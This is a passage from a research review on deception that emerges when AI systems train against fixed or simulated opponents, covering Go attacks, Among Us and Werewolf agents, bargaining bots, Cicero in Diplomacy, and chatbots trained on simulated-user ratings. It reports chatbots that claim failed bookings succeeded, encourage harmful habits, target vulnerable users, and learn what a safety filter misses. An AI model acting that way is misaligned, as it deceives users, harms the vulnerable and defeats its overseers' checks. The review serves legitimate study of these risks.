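| After nine rounds | Cyclic, continued from the previous round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
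| After nine rounds | Cyclic, from an early attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, from an early attacker | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Each defended program lost to a new attacker, and nearly all the attacks were cyclic again. The percentage for the transformer program is so high because the researchers had trained that program only briefly, though it still beat professionals in two games out of three.

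The nine rounds did give partial protection. The final program lost only a few per cent of games to the attackers it had already met, and one of the new attackers beat it only when the program searched little. Training the program to resist nine successive attackers took 282 processor-days, while training the nine attackers that followed took 5,114. Defending against a known attack therefore takes much less computation than finding enough different attacks to train on.

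The Go experts on the team saw the cyclic attacks as minor variations on one idea. A human amateur who understood one could almost certainly stop them all, for example by capturing the small inner group before the loop is in danger. The programs learned to handle the versions they had seen but lost when the loop had a different size or a different shape inside it. So an opponent that adapts may remain vulnerable if it learns only the details of each trick.

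More recent work on other systems found similar patterns. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied a neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers. Retraining the network cut successful attacks on its main weak point by 96%, but a newly trained attacker found another weak point. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes training an attacking and a defending language model together. The defender steadily improved against attacks it had not trained on, but later attackers also became better at breaking nearly every version of it.

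In these experiments, whether a trick works depends largely on which side trained last. All the Go programs were frozen while they played. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update a program while an attacker is still learning to exploit it, but they didn't test any.

### Are these deceptions?

The premature pass counts as deception in the wider sense if KataGo acted on a false expectation. KataGo calculates its chance of winning, which shows what it expected. It put that chance above 99.5% when it passed, and the pass lost the game. The cyclic attack also fits, because KataGo leaves the loop undefended while it still estimates that it is almost certain to win.

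A strong move at Go is still good against an opponent who understands it, so an ordinary win isn't a deception, even though the loser has usually misjudged something. The attackers' moves, by contrast, give up most of the board and are worth very little unless the opponent makes one particular mistake, which is why novices beat the attackers.

Unlike an equilibrium bluff in poker, neither attack could fool an opponent who judged the position correctly, because the whole Go board is visible.

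It is harder to say whether the humanoid attackers use deception. Masking shows that the runner falls because of what it sees, but the experiment doesn't show that the runner expects anything false. Its network turns observations into joint movements, and the attacker's postures produced activity in the network unlike any that occurs against a normal opponent. Shining a bright light at a driver also works through what the driver sees, but we wouldn't usually call that deception. The later attacker uses only physical force to trip the runner.

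### Shared and peculiar weaknesses

The gift attack is the clearest case of a trick that doesn't transfer. KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, apparently because it predicts that it can take one back. A rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture, and a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed dead survives. The attack won 91% of games against the version of KataGo it was trained against. It won none against the 2022 version or the transformer program, even when they used only four visits per move. Pelrine could reproduce the attack only against KataGo with a single visit, because the attack needs a delicate balance between the values of moves all over the board.

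The cyclic weakness, by contrast, appears in programs from several developers. Even the original attacker, which had trained only on KataGo, won 2.5% of games against the transformer program at 512 visits. Because the transformer shares the weakness, KataGo's type of network can't be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, which all these programs use in much the same form. Closed loops are rare in normal games, so a program that plays only copies of itself seldom has to judge one. The transformer program also became more vulnerable as its play improved.

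Even when two programs share a weakness, attacks can transfer better in one direction than the other. The attacker from the ninth round had never trained against the December 2023 KataGo, but it beat that program in 36% of games at 4,096 visits. A cyclic attacker trained on the December 2023 KataGo won only 5% of games against the program from the nine rounds, presumably because that program had been exposed to a wider range of loops.

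A high win rate against one frozen victim therefore can't show whether a trick works only on that victim. The gift attack and the cyclic attack both won most of their games in training, and only matches against other opponents revealed the difference.

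## Language games: hidden roles, negotiation and Diplomacy

The effect of a sentence depends on the listener, whereas a move in Go changes the board in the same way against any opponent. "I saw Green leave the room" changes votes only if the other players believe it, and a program's training partners may have learned to believe things that nobody else would. A program that learns to talk can also settle on a private code that only its training partners understand. Researchers have studied both problems in games with hidden roles, in bargaining and in the board game Diplomacy, and in several cases tested the trained programs on people.

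### Among Us: rewarding messages that change beliefs

In the video game Among Us, most players are crewmates with tasks to finish, while an imposter tries to kill them without being identified. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduced a text version with four crewmates and one imposter. The players move around a small grid of rooms and see only what happens in their own room. When somebody reports a body, each survivor speaks twice and then votes on whom to eject. The crewmates win if they eject the imposter or finish their tasks, and the imposter wins when only one crewmate is left.

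A small language model played every role, and it learned without any examples of human games. The result of a game says little about which messages helped, so the researchers added a more direct reward. Before the discussion and after every message, their software asked each living crewmate whom they would vote for and recorded the probability they gave to the true imposter. Let $B_t$ be the sum of those probabilities at poll $t$. A crewmate who has just spoken earns

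$$r_t = B_t - B_{t-1}.$$

Suppose three surviving crewmates assign probabilities of 20%, 30% and 40% to the true imposter before a message, and 50%, 40% and 40% after it. A crewmate who sent the message would receive a reward of 0.4, the total increase, while an imposter who sent it would receive −0.4. The imposter is therefore rewarded directly for making other players' beliefs less accurate, whereas Miceli-Barone and colleagues rewarded their haggling buyer only for profit, and its dishonesty was a side effect.

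The crewmates also practised predicting the imposter's identity from what they had seen and heard. With both kinds of training, they won about twice as often as crewmates trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Most of the improvement came from the prediction training, and the reward for speaking added relatively little.

In early runs, where all the crewmates learned together, they sometimes adopted a convention of producing blank lines on their turns, so that only the imposter spoke, and then voting out the speaker. In other cases they all waited in the starting room, where they would either witness the murder or vote out whoever left. These conventions won nearly every game in the first round of training, when the imposter was frozen, but an imposter who knew about the silence could keep quiet too. Staying silent is barely deception, but it depends on the imposter not knowing the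 convention, just as constant bluffing in Kuhn poker depends on the opponent folding too often.

Sarkar and colleagues solved the problem by freezing one of the crewmates. Because it could not adopt a new convention, a rule such as "vote out anyone who talks" would have risked voting out a teammate. Freezing a teammate made the learner's strategy more general here, although freezing an opponent tends to make it narrower.

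The researchers then ran several rounds in which imposters trained to beat the current crewmates, and crewmates trained against earlier imposters. After a few rounds, the crewmates' win rate settled between 0.51 and 0.56, depending on the random seed. Even the crewmates from the first round held up fairly well against an imposter trained specifically to beat them. But these imposters were small language models too, so a more capable imposter might find weaknesses they missed.

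### What the imposters learned, and what they already knew

The trained imposters copied the way crewmates talked and accused somebody else when they were suspected. This sometimes worked, because crewmates who hadn't seen the murder tended to support whatever other players claimed. In one published game, the imposter, Pink, accused an innocent player, Orange. Another crewmate joined in voting against Orange, and the imposter won.

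It is less clear that training produced these tactics. Sarkar and colleagues saw the same tactics, to a lesser extent, in untrained imposters, probably because a language model tends to continue in the style of the conversation so far. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) also found that counter-accusation was almost universal among ten language models with no special training for the game.

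Their game, Mini-Mafia, reduces the hidden-role game to one decision. A detective knows who the mafioso is and says so, the mafioso denies it, and a villager has to decide which of them to believe. Costa and Vicente describe the mafioso's chance of winning, $p$, with the formula

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = v\,(m-d),$$

where $m$ is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, $d$ is the detective's skill at getting the truth across, and $v$ is how strongly the villager responds to the difference. If the detective is better by one unit, the mafioso wins 12% of games against a villager with $v=2$, 38% against one with $v=0.5$, and 50% against one with $v=0$, who is in effect voting at random. In their experiments, the best villager model voted correctly 85.7% of the time and the worst 50.6%. A lie that succeeds half the time may therefore say more about the listener than about the liar.

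According to the formula, a better liar does better against every villager whose $v$ is positive, so no lie works only on one listener. Costa and Vicente tested this by predicting results for combinations of models they had left out of the fit. Their error was 76.6% lower than if they had always predicted 50%. This suggests that untrained models differ mainly in their general skill at lying, although every combination used the same model in at least two of the three roles. Training against one listener could produce more specialised lies.

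Sarkar and colleagues found that crewmates in Among Us also often invented whatever evidence was most convincing. In another published game, a crewmate, Green, announced that Red had killed Blue. Blue was alive and spoke next, agreeing that Red was the imposter. Red really was the imposter, and the group voted Red out.

This is unsurprising, because speakers get the same reward for moving votes towards the imposter whether their story is true or invented. Training the listeners may not correct this, because a listener rewarded for naming the imposter should trust anyone whose accusations are usually right, however bad the evidence. The researchers don't know whether the inventions come from the small model's poor memory or would persist in larger models.

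### Werewolf: do varied opponents help?

Werewolf, also called Mafia, has a similar structure but no map, so players have less evidence to check claims against. In the seven-player version, two werewolves kill a player each night. The village side includes a Seer, who can check one player's role each night, and a Doctor, who can protect one player.

Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*, trained a language model through three rounds of self-play. In each round, they grouped the model's statements into a limited number of types, used a poker-solving algorithm to work out when each type was useful, and then trained the model to prefer the better ones. In the first round, some werewolves revealed their role. Later they stopped and instead pretended to be the Seer, inventing results for their night-time checks. They also learned to defend their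 fellow werewolf and direct suspicion at others.

The fake Seer claim resembles a poker bluff that survives self-play. The village can't safely ignore everyone who claims to be the Seer, because the real Seer has to make the same claim to share what they know. Against the final version of the system, the werewolves' win rate rose from 54% in the first round to 73% in the third, and the village's rose from 18% to 27%. These results measure improvement within the model's own line of training, not how well its lies would work against a village that searched for their weaknesses.

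Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent KTO*, tested more directly whether the choice of opponents matters. They began with a model that had learned nine-player Werewolf from expert players' games, then trained two versions of it on 20,000 examples each. One version trained on games that the starting model played only against itself, and the other on games with a varied pool of models. The table gives win rates for both versions and the starting model. The "hybrid agent" combines a language model with a separately trained decision-making policy.

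| Opponent | Starting model | Trained on games against itself | Trained on games with a varied pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 62% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 44% | 63% |
| Hybrid agent | 42% | 29% | 45% |

The first method trained the learner against a fixed opponent, although Ye and colleagues call it self-play, because the model that supplied the games did not change as the learner improved. The resulting transfer gap is 18 percentage points against GPT-4o and 33 against the hybrid agent. Part of that gap is due to the opponents' strength, since the hybrid agent also beat the starting model. But the training also seems to have made the model worse against both outside opponents. Ye and colleagues say such training can make a model rigid, so that it plays well when two players claim to be the Seer but much worse when only one does, or more than three do.

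The comparison is biased toward the version trained on varied games, because its training pool included both GPT-4o and an agent of the hybrid type, which were unfamiliar to the other version. When the two versions played each other, each won half the games.

An earlier comparison found a smaller difference. In *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), a language model proposes three actions and a small trained network chooses one. The network trained with a pool of its past versions and six fixed characters, such as a quiet follower and an aggressive accuser. Against copies of itself, this agent won 30% of games on the village side and 70% as a werewolf. A version trained by self-play won 26% and 66% against the same opponent. These differences are about the size of the reported uncertainty.

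That study also tested the agent in games with six human players, who knew which player was the AI. It won 67% of its games as a werewolf, compared with 66% for a human in the same seat and 54% for an agent without the trained network. The agent's policy was learned entirely among language models but still worked well against people, although a werewolf's success also depends on voting and on whom it kills. Each group played 30 games in a row, ten of them with this agent, but the published averages don't show whether people got better at catching it.

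Ye and colleagues also tested a larger version of their model against teams of people who had each played more than a thousand games. It won seven of ten games as the werewolves and five of ten as the village. This is impressive against such opponents, but 20 games are too few to tell us much about whether the players could have learned to beat it.

### Bargaining with a frozen imitation of people

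Hidden-role games reward lying by design. Players can also bargain well without lying, so deception that emerges from training on bargaining is more informative. For *Deal or No Deal* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues collected 5,808 conversations in which two people divided a few books, hats and balls. Each person knew only how much they themselves valued each item, and the whole collection was worth 10 points to each. Both got nothing if they failed to agree.

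The researchers trained a small neural network to imitate these conversations. They then improved it with reinforcement learning, using a frozen copy of the imitation network as its partner, in effect an early simulated user.

The researchers had found that when both agents learned, their messages drifted away from human language. The reward depends only on the final division, so two learners can change what their words mean as long as they change together. A frozen partner still interprets messages as the people in the data did, which encourages the learner to keep using recognisable English. To guard further against drift, the researchers followed every four reinforcement updates with one update on the human conversations.

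The frozen partner kept the language intelligible, but the agent still learned to deceive. Lewis and colleagues found many cases in which an agent pretended to want an item that was worthless to it so that it could later concede it. In one conversation with a person, four books and a ball were worth nothing to the agent, and two hats were worth 5 points each. The agent offered the ball in exchange for everything else. When the person refused, it asked for only the hats. The person agreed, and the agent got all 10 possible points. Nobody had programmed the tactic, and the people in the training data were generally honest.

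The agent in this example also planned ahead. Before each turn, it generated ten candidate messages, simulated five ways the conversation might continue after each, and chose the message with the best average result. The simulated replies came from its own model of how people talk, so planning could exploit errors in that model just as training could. The table compares average scores, counting failed negotiations as zero.

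| Agent | Score against frozen partner | Deals with frozen partner | Score against people | Deals with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 87.9% | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| With reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 89.9% | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| With planning | 7.3 | 92.9% | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| With both | 8.3 | 94.4% | 4.6 | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning and planning together raised the agent's score against the frozen partner by almost 3 points, but against people it did no better than the simple imitation agent. When people made a deal with it, it averaged 8.0 points, compared with 6.2 for the imitation agent, but so many people walked away that this advantage disappeared. People often preferred getting nothing to giving in, whereas the frozen partner usually gave in.

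Lewis and colleagues attribute much of this to stubbornness. The agents tended to repeat the same demand in different words, which worked better on the frozen partner than on people. They also sometimes opened a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which people found frustrating. In the human data, such openings usually ended the negotiation, so the agents may have learned that these phrases made their offers more likely to succeed.

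The table therefore shows a large transfer gap for the whole bargaining strategy, but it doesn't show one for feigned interest alone. Feigned interest worked on at least one person, but Lewis and colleagues don't report how often it succeeded. It may transfer better than stubbornness, because a person in a single negotiation can't see what the items are worth to the other side. The people in these tests also believed they were bargaining with another person.

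### Self-play when interests partly coincide

Later work suggests that self-play with a stronger language model doesn't have to degrade its English or make it lie. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) used the same bargaining game with GPT-3.5. In each of ten rounds, two copies of the model played 500 games, and the researchers then trained the model on the conversations that scored above average.

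They also varied how far the players' interests coincided. If a player's own items are worth $X$ and the other player's are worth $Y$, the reward is

$$R = X+\lambda Y.$$

With $\lambda=0$, each player is scored only on their own items, as in the original game. With $\lambda=1$, both are scored on the combined total, and with $\lambda=-1$, the game is zero-sum, like SPIRAL's negotiation game.

In the original game, the average score rose from 0.4 to 5.8 in self-play and from 0.8 to 4.9 against people. But the model had rarely reached a valid agreement at the start. With people, the agreement rate rose from 13.3% to 76.5%, which accounts for the whole improvement. Among games that ended in a deal, the later models did no better than the earlier ones, so the model had learned the rules of the game rather than how to negotiate better deals.

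Liao and colleagues then used GPT-4 to flag messages in which the model misstated what an item was worth to it, proposed an impossible division, or contradicted what the players had already agreed. The share of flagged messages fell from 27% to 6% in the original game and from 24% to 4% in the fully cooperative one. The researchers contrast this with Lewis and colleagues' findings and conclude that mostly honest messages can be a reasonable strategy even when interests partly conflict.

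That conclusion is plausible, but the measure combines lies with mistakes. A model counts as inconsistent whether it invents items by mistake or deliberately exaggerates its interest in a hat. Since the rate fell by about as much in the cooperative game, where there is nothing to gain from lying, most of the decline probably came from fewer mistakes. At the start, the easiest way to score more was to reach an agreement. Once a model agrees in 96% of its games, its next gains have to come from something else, which might be misleading its partner.

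When the players' interests were directly opposed, what the model learned through self-play did not carry over to other opponents. It became better at reaching agreements with itself, but it did not improve against GPT-4, and in preliminary tests it routinely failed to agree with people. Failing to agree isn't necessarily bad play in this version of the game, since a player who refuses every deal is guaranteed a score of zero.

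The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of freezing the partner. Liao and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may have been too few for the copies to develop habits that only they shared. They also suggest that a language model trained on text from many people may behave somewhat like a population of different partners, even when it plays itself.

### Diplomacy: private conventions and human play

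Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, who represent European powers before the First World War and compete for 34 supply centres. They negotiate privately and then reveal their moves at the same time. No agreement is binding, but a player without allies rarely does well. Players can therefore benefit from both cooperation and well-timed betrayal.

Self-play has a serious weakness in Diplomacy, even in the version without messages. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) discusses an earlier program, DORA, which learned without human data. DORA became superhuman at a two-player version of the game, but in the full seven-player game it played poorly with anyone except copies of itself.

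Lewis and colleagues' agent learned habits that fit its frozen partner too closely. DORA's partners learned alongside it, but the group could settle on ways of playing that no outsider shared. Players who follow different equilibria can do badly together, as in the Battle of the Sexes.

Driving is a simpler example. If everyone keeps left or everyone keeps right, nobody crashes, so a program that trains only with copies of itself could learn either convention. It might learn to keep left and then encounter people who keep right. More training with itself wouldn't help, because it already drives perfectly with its copies.

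One remedy is to give the program a penalty for straying from human play. Researchers first train a policy $\tau$ to imitate people's games. In simplified form, the program then looks for a policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$u(\pi)-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\tau),$$

where $u(\pi)$ is its average payoff and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy is from the human one. The number $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. For a policy that always makes the same move, the divergence is the natural logarithm of 1 divided by the probability that people make that move.

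Suppose people keep right 90% of the time. The penalty is about $0.11\lambda$ for always keeping right and about $2.3\lambda$ for always keeping left. Both earn the same payoff in self-play, so even a small penalty is enough to select the human convention. The program would still switch to keeping left if that were worth at least $2.2\lambda$ more. The method can therefore produce play that fits in with people but is stronger than theirs.

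Bakhtin and colleagues report that an earlier program that searched for good moves with such a penalty predicted human moves at least as well as pure imitation did, and played much better. They built the same idea into reinforcement learning. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, their two agents had higher average scores than everyone else who played more than two games.

This kind of penalty also discourages a program from learning deceptive tricks that depend on a private convention. Such tricks would probably fail with people anyway. But if the training partners stay close to human play too, they will tend to make the same mistakes as people, so a trick that exploits those mistakes in training is more likely to work on real people.

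### How often Cicero deceived and persuaded people

In 2022 researchers at Meta introduced Cicero, which plays the full version of Diplomacy and negotiates in ordinary English. It scored more than twice the human average in an online league and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. One part of the program plans moves, and a language model then writes messages that fit the plan.

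Cicero's designers described it as largely honest and helpful towards the players it talks to. The design partly supports this, because Cicero's messages reflect the moves it intends to make when it writes them. Reinforcement learning trained its choice of moves but did not directly control its messages, which Sarkar and colleagues see as a limit on how much the messages can improve. This also means that, unlike the Among Us imposters, Cicero was not rewarded for finding misleading words. However, Cicero can change its plan after sending a message, so a promise that was accurate when Cicero made it can turn out to be false, and the other player may not be told.

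*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) studied 24 games between Cicero and people recruited from Diplomacy forums. Each game had two to four humans, and Cicero played the remaining powers. The human players knew a computer was taking part, but not which powers it controlled. They labelled their own lies and marked the messages they suspected were lies.

The researchers also wrote software to compare messages with moves. It counted a broken commitment when a player said they would make a move and then didn't. It counted a persuasion attempt as successful when the other player made a suggested move that they had not planned before the conversation.

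| Sender and recipient | Broken commitments, as a share of messages | Success rate of persuasion attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% | 7.0% |

Cicero broke its word to people about half as often as they broke theirs to each other, and its attempts to persuade them succeeded about half as often as their attempts to persuade each other. People still suspected it of lying more, marking 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. They judged human messages poorly too, correctly identifying only five of the 45 messages to humans that their human senders had labelled as lies.

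The figures for broken commitments are rough. When Wongkamjan and colleagues checked a sample, only about half of the cases their software flagged were real, and it missed more than a quarter of the real ones. The software also can't detect deception that doesn't involve a specific move, so a skilled player can mislead others without being flagged. In one game, a human playing Italy agreed to an alliance with Cicero's Turkey and deceived it, but the software flagged nothing. The persuasion figures are more reliable, since about four in five of the flagged cases were real.

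People also lied more often to Cicero, labelling about 5% of their messages to it as lies, compared with about 2% of their messages to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues think people expected Cicero not to hold grudges. This would make it safer to lie to than a human player, who might retaliate later in the game.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It would have won about 14 if all the players had been equally good, because it controlled nearly 60% of the powers. It also held more supply centres than the human players did with each of the seven powers. Its success seems to have owed little to conversation. In 180 further games among copies of Cicero, the researchers had some copies send different kinds of messages and kept the others silent. The most useful kind gained only about 0.2 supply centres, with enough uncertainty that the real effect could be zero, whereas playing as France instead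 of Russia gained 2.8.

Cicero could therefore win without often deceiving or persuading people. Its record is weak evidence about systems that can succeed only by changing what people believe, or systems that are trained with rewards for what they say.

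## Language models trained on simulated users

Unlike Cicero's, a chatbot's reward can come directly from how users respond, such as thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Real conversations are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers often replace the person with a simulated user, a second language model instructed to play a customer, patient or voter. The simulated user writes the other half of the conversation, and its ratings of the chatbot's replies can also serve as the reward.

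A simulated user is a fixed opponent because its network and instructions stay the same while the chatbot trains. "Opponent" is a loose term here, since both usually do well if the user gets good help. But the chatbot's reward depends on the user's rating. If the simulator rates confident replies higher, training will make the chatbot sound more confident, regardless of whether it is right or would impress real people.

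Simulation also lets researchers study behaviour that would be unethical to try on people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes adding simulated participants to experiments with real ones, partly so the researchers could tell the model to act more adversarially than was acceptable with people.

### Rewarding a chatbot for approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on approval from simulated users in four kinds of conversation. Another language model generated roughly 128,000 different openings for these conversations.

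| Conversation | Situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user wants to continue a harmful habit, such as gambling, drinking or violence | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | The user wants a ticket or reservation, but the booking tool returns an error | Claim success, ignore the error or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking | Leave out the risks, so that the user is more likely to try it |
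| Politics | The user reveals an opinion while asking a question | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with prior safety training. In most of the conversations, the same model also rated the replies from the user's point of view, on a scale from 1 to 10. The reward was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the rating model gave each.

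In most runs, the chatbot held 160 conversations per environment in each round of training. The software treated the best-rated sixteenth as if the user had clicked thumbs up, and the worst-rated sixteenth as if the user had clicked thumbs down. A method called KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) then made replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second group less likely. KTO suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback because it works without paired replies to the same message. The updated chatbot held the next round of conversations, and the rounds continued until the ratings stopped rising.

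Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and explained how to hide it. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. They also got similar results with a simpler method that only imitates the best-rated conversations.

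The simulated users are more realistic in some conversations than in others. In the therapy conversations, the researchers' instructions made the users rate encouragement highly, so training found a weakness the researchers had put there. In the advice conversations, users who took the risk had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic. The booking tool fails far more often than a real one would, but the user's weakness there is realistic because a customer usually can't see the error message. The experiment shows that training quickly finds harmful replies if users reward them, but it doesn't measure how many real people would reward them.

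### Targeting the vulnerable 2%

The researchers then made only some of the therapy users vulnerable. Each user came with a short background note, like the memory that some chatbots keep. The notes suggested that vulnerable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

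Suppose encouraging a harmful habit raises a vulnerable user's rating by 3 points and lowers anyone else's by 3. If 2% of users are vulnerable, encouraging everyone lowers the average rating by 2.88 points, but encouraging only the vulnerable users raises it by 0.06. A model that can identify vulnerable users can raise its average rating this way however few there are, just as a poker player who can recognise opponents who fold too often can gain by bluffing only them. A developer who watched only the average rating would hardly notice the change.

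In a population where half the users were vulnerable, Williams and colleagues replaced the character traits in the chatbot's notes with a favourite colour, red for vulnerable users and blue for the rest. The chatbot still learned to target the vulnerable users, and did so faster than with the original notes. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may make a model more careful at first.

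In another version, vulnerable users and other users began conversations the same way, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by how they responded. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with other users. It did not always recognize which users were vulnerable, and the 20% figure would probably change if vulnerable users were rarer, because the chatbot would then be more likely to guess wrong.

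### Safeguards and standard tests

Continuing safety training alongside the training on user ratings reduced harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations only a little. Williams and colleagues mixed two public safety datasets into every round, and the reduction was small even when this material made up three quarters of the training data.

They also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but none of the versions they tried worked best in every setting. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to raise doubts about whether the user should book at all, which the filter was less likely to catch. The filter was a fixed opponent, so the chatbot could learn what it missed.

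In the therapy and politics conversations, the judge removed much of the openly harmful material, but the chatbot still became openly harmful after training on the borderline conversations that remained. Filtering training data can therefore fail to prevent a behaviour even when the filter detects it reliably.

Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little or no change after training. The chatbot that targeted 2% of therapy users scored no differently from the original model. This makes sense because the test questions didn't contain the cues that set off the harmful behaviour. Adding safety data to the training sometimes improved the scores without making the chatbot much safer. A language model could detect open encouragement of harm when it read conversations like those used in training, but normally only the developer would have those conversations. Subtler steering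 was still hard to detect.

The researchers also asked a trained therapy chatbot to write out its reasoning before replying. In that reasoning, the chatbot almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it often expressed a willingness to mislead users for their own benefit. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", although a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

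### Competing for simulated audiences

Williams and colleagues chose situations where harmful replies could earn approval. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied more ordinary competition. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, the model wrote two messages, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. The model then trained on the message the majority chose.

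With a method called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what each audience member thought of the messages. The table gives results for this method on about 1,000 new items per task. A win rate of 50% would mean the trained model did no better than the original. GPT-4o judged which messages misrepresented a product or contained disinformation.

| Task and model | Win rate after training | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
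|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone. Some figures in the paper's abstract pair a gain from one model or method with a rise in deception from another, so they don't describe a single trained model.

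The number of Qwen's social media posts with disinformation rose from about 17 to about 49 out of 1,024, and repeated judging gave almost the same figures. The rise in Llama's deceptive sales pitches is much less certain. In two of the three runs in which GPT-4o judged the pitches, 2.54% were deceptive both before and after training. On social media, Llama became more popular while spreading less disinformation.

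The results also depended on the simulated audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with people described by age, education, income and similar facts instead of by short biographies. Misrepresentation in sales and populist language in campaign statements still rose on average, but disinformation in campaign statements did not. All the simulated people ran on the same language model, so changing their descriptions was enough to change the results of training.

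El and Zou then showed real people pairs of product descriptions, one from the original Llama model and one from the trained model. People preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, almost the same as the simulated audience's 55.9%. The skill clearly transferred, but deception can explain little of it, because GPT-4o flagged only about 2.6% of the trained model's descriptions as deceptive. If the rate was similar in the descriptions people read, and every deceptive one won instead of half of them, deception would account for about 1.3 of the 6.2 percentage points above 50%. El and Zou also note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented claims, so training on their feedback might produce less deception.

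### How simulated users differ from people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with people more systematically in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same customer-service agent. They scored each simulator out of 100 for how closely its behaviour, its ratings and the agent's success rate matched those from the sessions with people. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

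Simulated customers were more polite, more talkative and more alike than real ones. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% contained polite language, compared with 15%. Simulators tended to give all the relevant details at once. When something went wrong, people sometimes got angry, while simulators more often suggested another approach. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people but up to 77.8% with simulators.

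Zhou and colleagues found that one simulator, GPT-5.1, gave the agent higher ratings than people did for seeming human and being worth using again. If a simulator simply adds two points to every rating, the best reply stays the same, so a learner has nothing to exploit. It is a bigger problem if the simulator overlooks something that would annoy a person, because a reply with that fault then scores as well as one without it. The bargaining agent's stubbornness in Lewis and colleagues' experiment was a fault of this kind.

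A simulated person can also be very easy to persuade. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda, 2026) describes a fundraising program trained on donors played by a language model. The program earned reward for agreement and donations and lost some when donors changed their minds. In a published example, the donor agrees to give after three messages. When the fundraiser asks how much, the donor asks whether two dollars would be comfortable for the fundraiser, as though their roles were reversed.

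Zhou and colleagues found no reliable link between a language model's general ability and how realistically it simulates people, except among GPT models. They also rewrote one simulator's instructions to correct the differences they had found between it and real people. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall score in a small test fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

### More realistic simulators

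Researchers have also tested whether more realistic simulators produce assistants that work better with people. Suh, Raj and colleagues (*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, 2026) trained copies of one small assistant with different simulators and kept everything else the same. One simulator was a language model told to play a user. Another, the "fitted" simulator, was trained on users' messages from real chatbot conversations. Separate language models judged the conversations, so the simulators affected training only through the messages they wrote.

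In the final test, 283 people worked on writing tasks with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn. In the table, the scores with simulators are out of 100.

| Assistant | Score with role-playing simulator | Score with fitted simulator | Win rate with people against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Trained with role-playing simulator | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
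| Trained with fitted simulator | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

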